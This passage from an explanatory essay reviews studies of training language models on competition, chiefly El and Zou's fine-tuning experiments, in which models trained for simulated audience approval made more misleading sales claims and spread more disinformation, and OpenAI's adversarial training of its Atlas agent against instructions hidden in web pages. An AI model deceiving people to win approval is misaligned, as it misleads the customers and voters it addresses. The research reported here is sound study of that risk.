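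In these experiments, one language model imitated another, which may be easier than imitating a person. The negotiator also had many chances to learn about the same opponent, whereas someone buying a house or settling a lawsuit usually gets one. The method beat opponents that used three other techniques for learning from past negotiations, but none of them had trained specifically to mislead it, for example by faking a habit and then dropping it when the stakes were high.

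### Training on what wins

The remaining option is to train the model itself on the results of competition. SPIRAL and MARSHAL did this with small games, which also improved the models' reasoning. But a model trained to win customers or votes could learn undesirable behavior.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

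During training, the model wrote two messages about the same item. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the comments.

In the tests, simulated people chose between each trained model's messages and those of the original model. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives results for the second version of the method. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

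| Task | Model | Win rate against the original model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A social media post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

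Qwen's social media disinformation rose substantially, from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by only about three out of 1,024. The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The abstract's election figures combine results from different models.

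El and Zou tested one case with people, and the gain in persuasiveness carried over. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive, but the harmful effects were less consistent. Misleading sales claims rose by 18% on average and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and content encouraging unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

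These experiments don't show that competition caused the deception. The "rival" in training was a second draft by the same model, which couldn't respond to the first draft and didn't adapt to beat it. The only comparison was with the untrained model. Isolating the effect of competition would also have required training a model on messages that people rated one at a time. If deception rose just as much in that model, the cause would be training for approval.

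Other evidence suggests that training for approval is enough. The large British persuasion trials involved no rival, yet the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Asking raters to choose between two drafts is also a standard way to collect feedback for training ordinary assistants, so most chatbots have already had some competitive training if such comparisons count.

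Training against a real rival might even discourage lying. A competing seller could point out that nothing in the description mentions silicone, so the model might learn to avoid claims that are easy to disprove. Or it might learn to make false claims that are hard to check. El and Zou's design can't show which would happen, because neither competitor could reply to the other's message.

### What developers disclose

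When researchers call a model untuned, they mean that they didn't train it themselves, but its developer may already have trained it on poker, sales conversations or simulated rivals. System cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests, usually describe training too briefly and generally to rule out practice against opponents.

DeepSeek's more detailed 2025 report on its R1 model describes reinforcement learning that relied heavily on maths and coding problems, which had answers a program could check and involved no opponent. Liu and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, also describe large reasoning models as trained heavily on single-agent tasks such as maths and coding, but this is a general remark about the field and not evidence of how Google trained Gemini.

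Developers have been more open about adversarial training for security. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it protected the agent in its Atlas browser from instructions hidden in web pages. The company trained an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, then trained the agent against the attacks that succeeded. The attacker is a full adversarial training partner, but it teaches the agent to resist manipulation, a much narrower skill than negotiation.

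Developers also control some of what their customers can train models to do. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task because of its political content. They met no similar restriction on training for sales or social media.

A model's behaviour offers some clues about its training. A model that had practised poker extensively against copies of itself would probably not misread 2% of its hands or raise again only with its best ones. Failures like these are more informative than successes, because they show that the training was not enough, whatever it included. Undisclosed practice against rivals may have contributed to a success such as out-arguing champion debaters.
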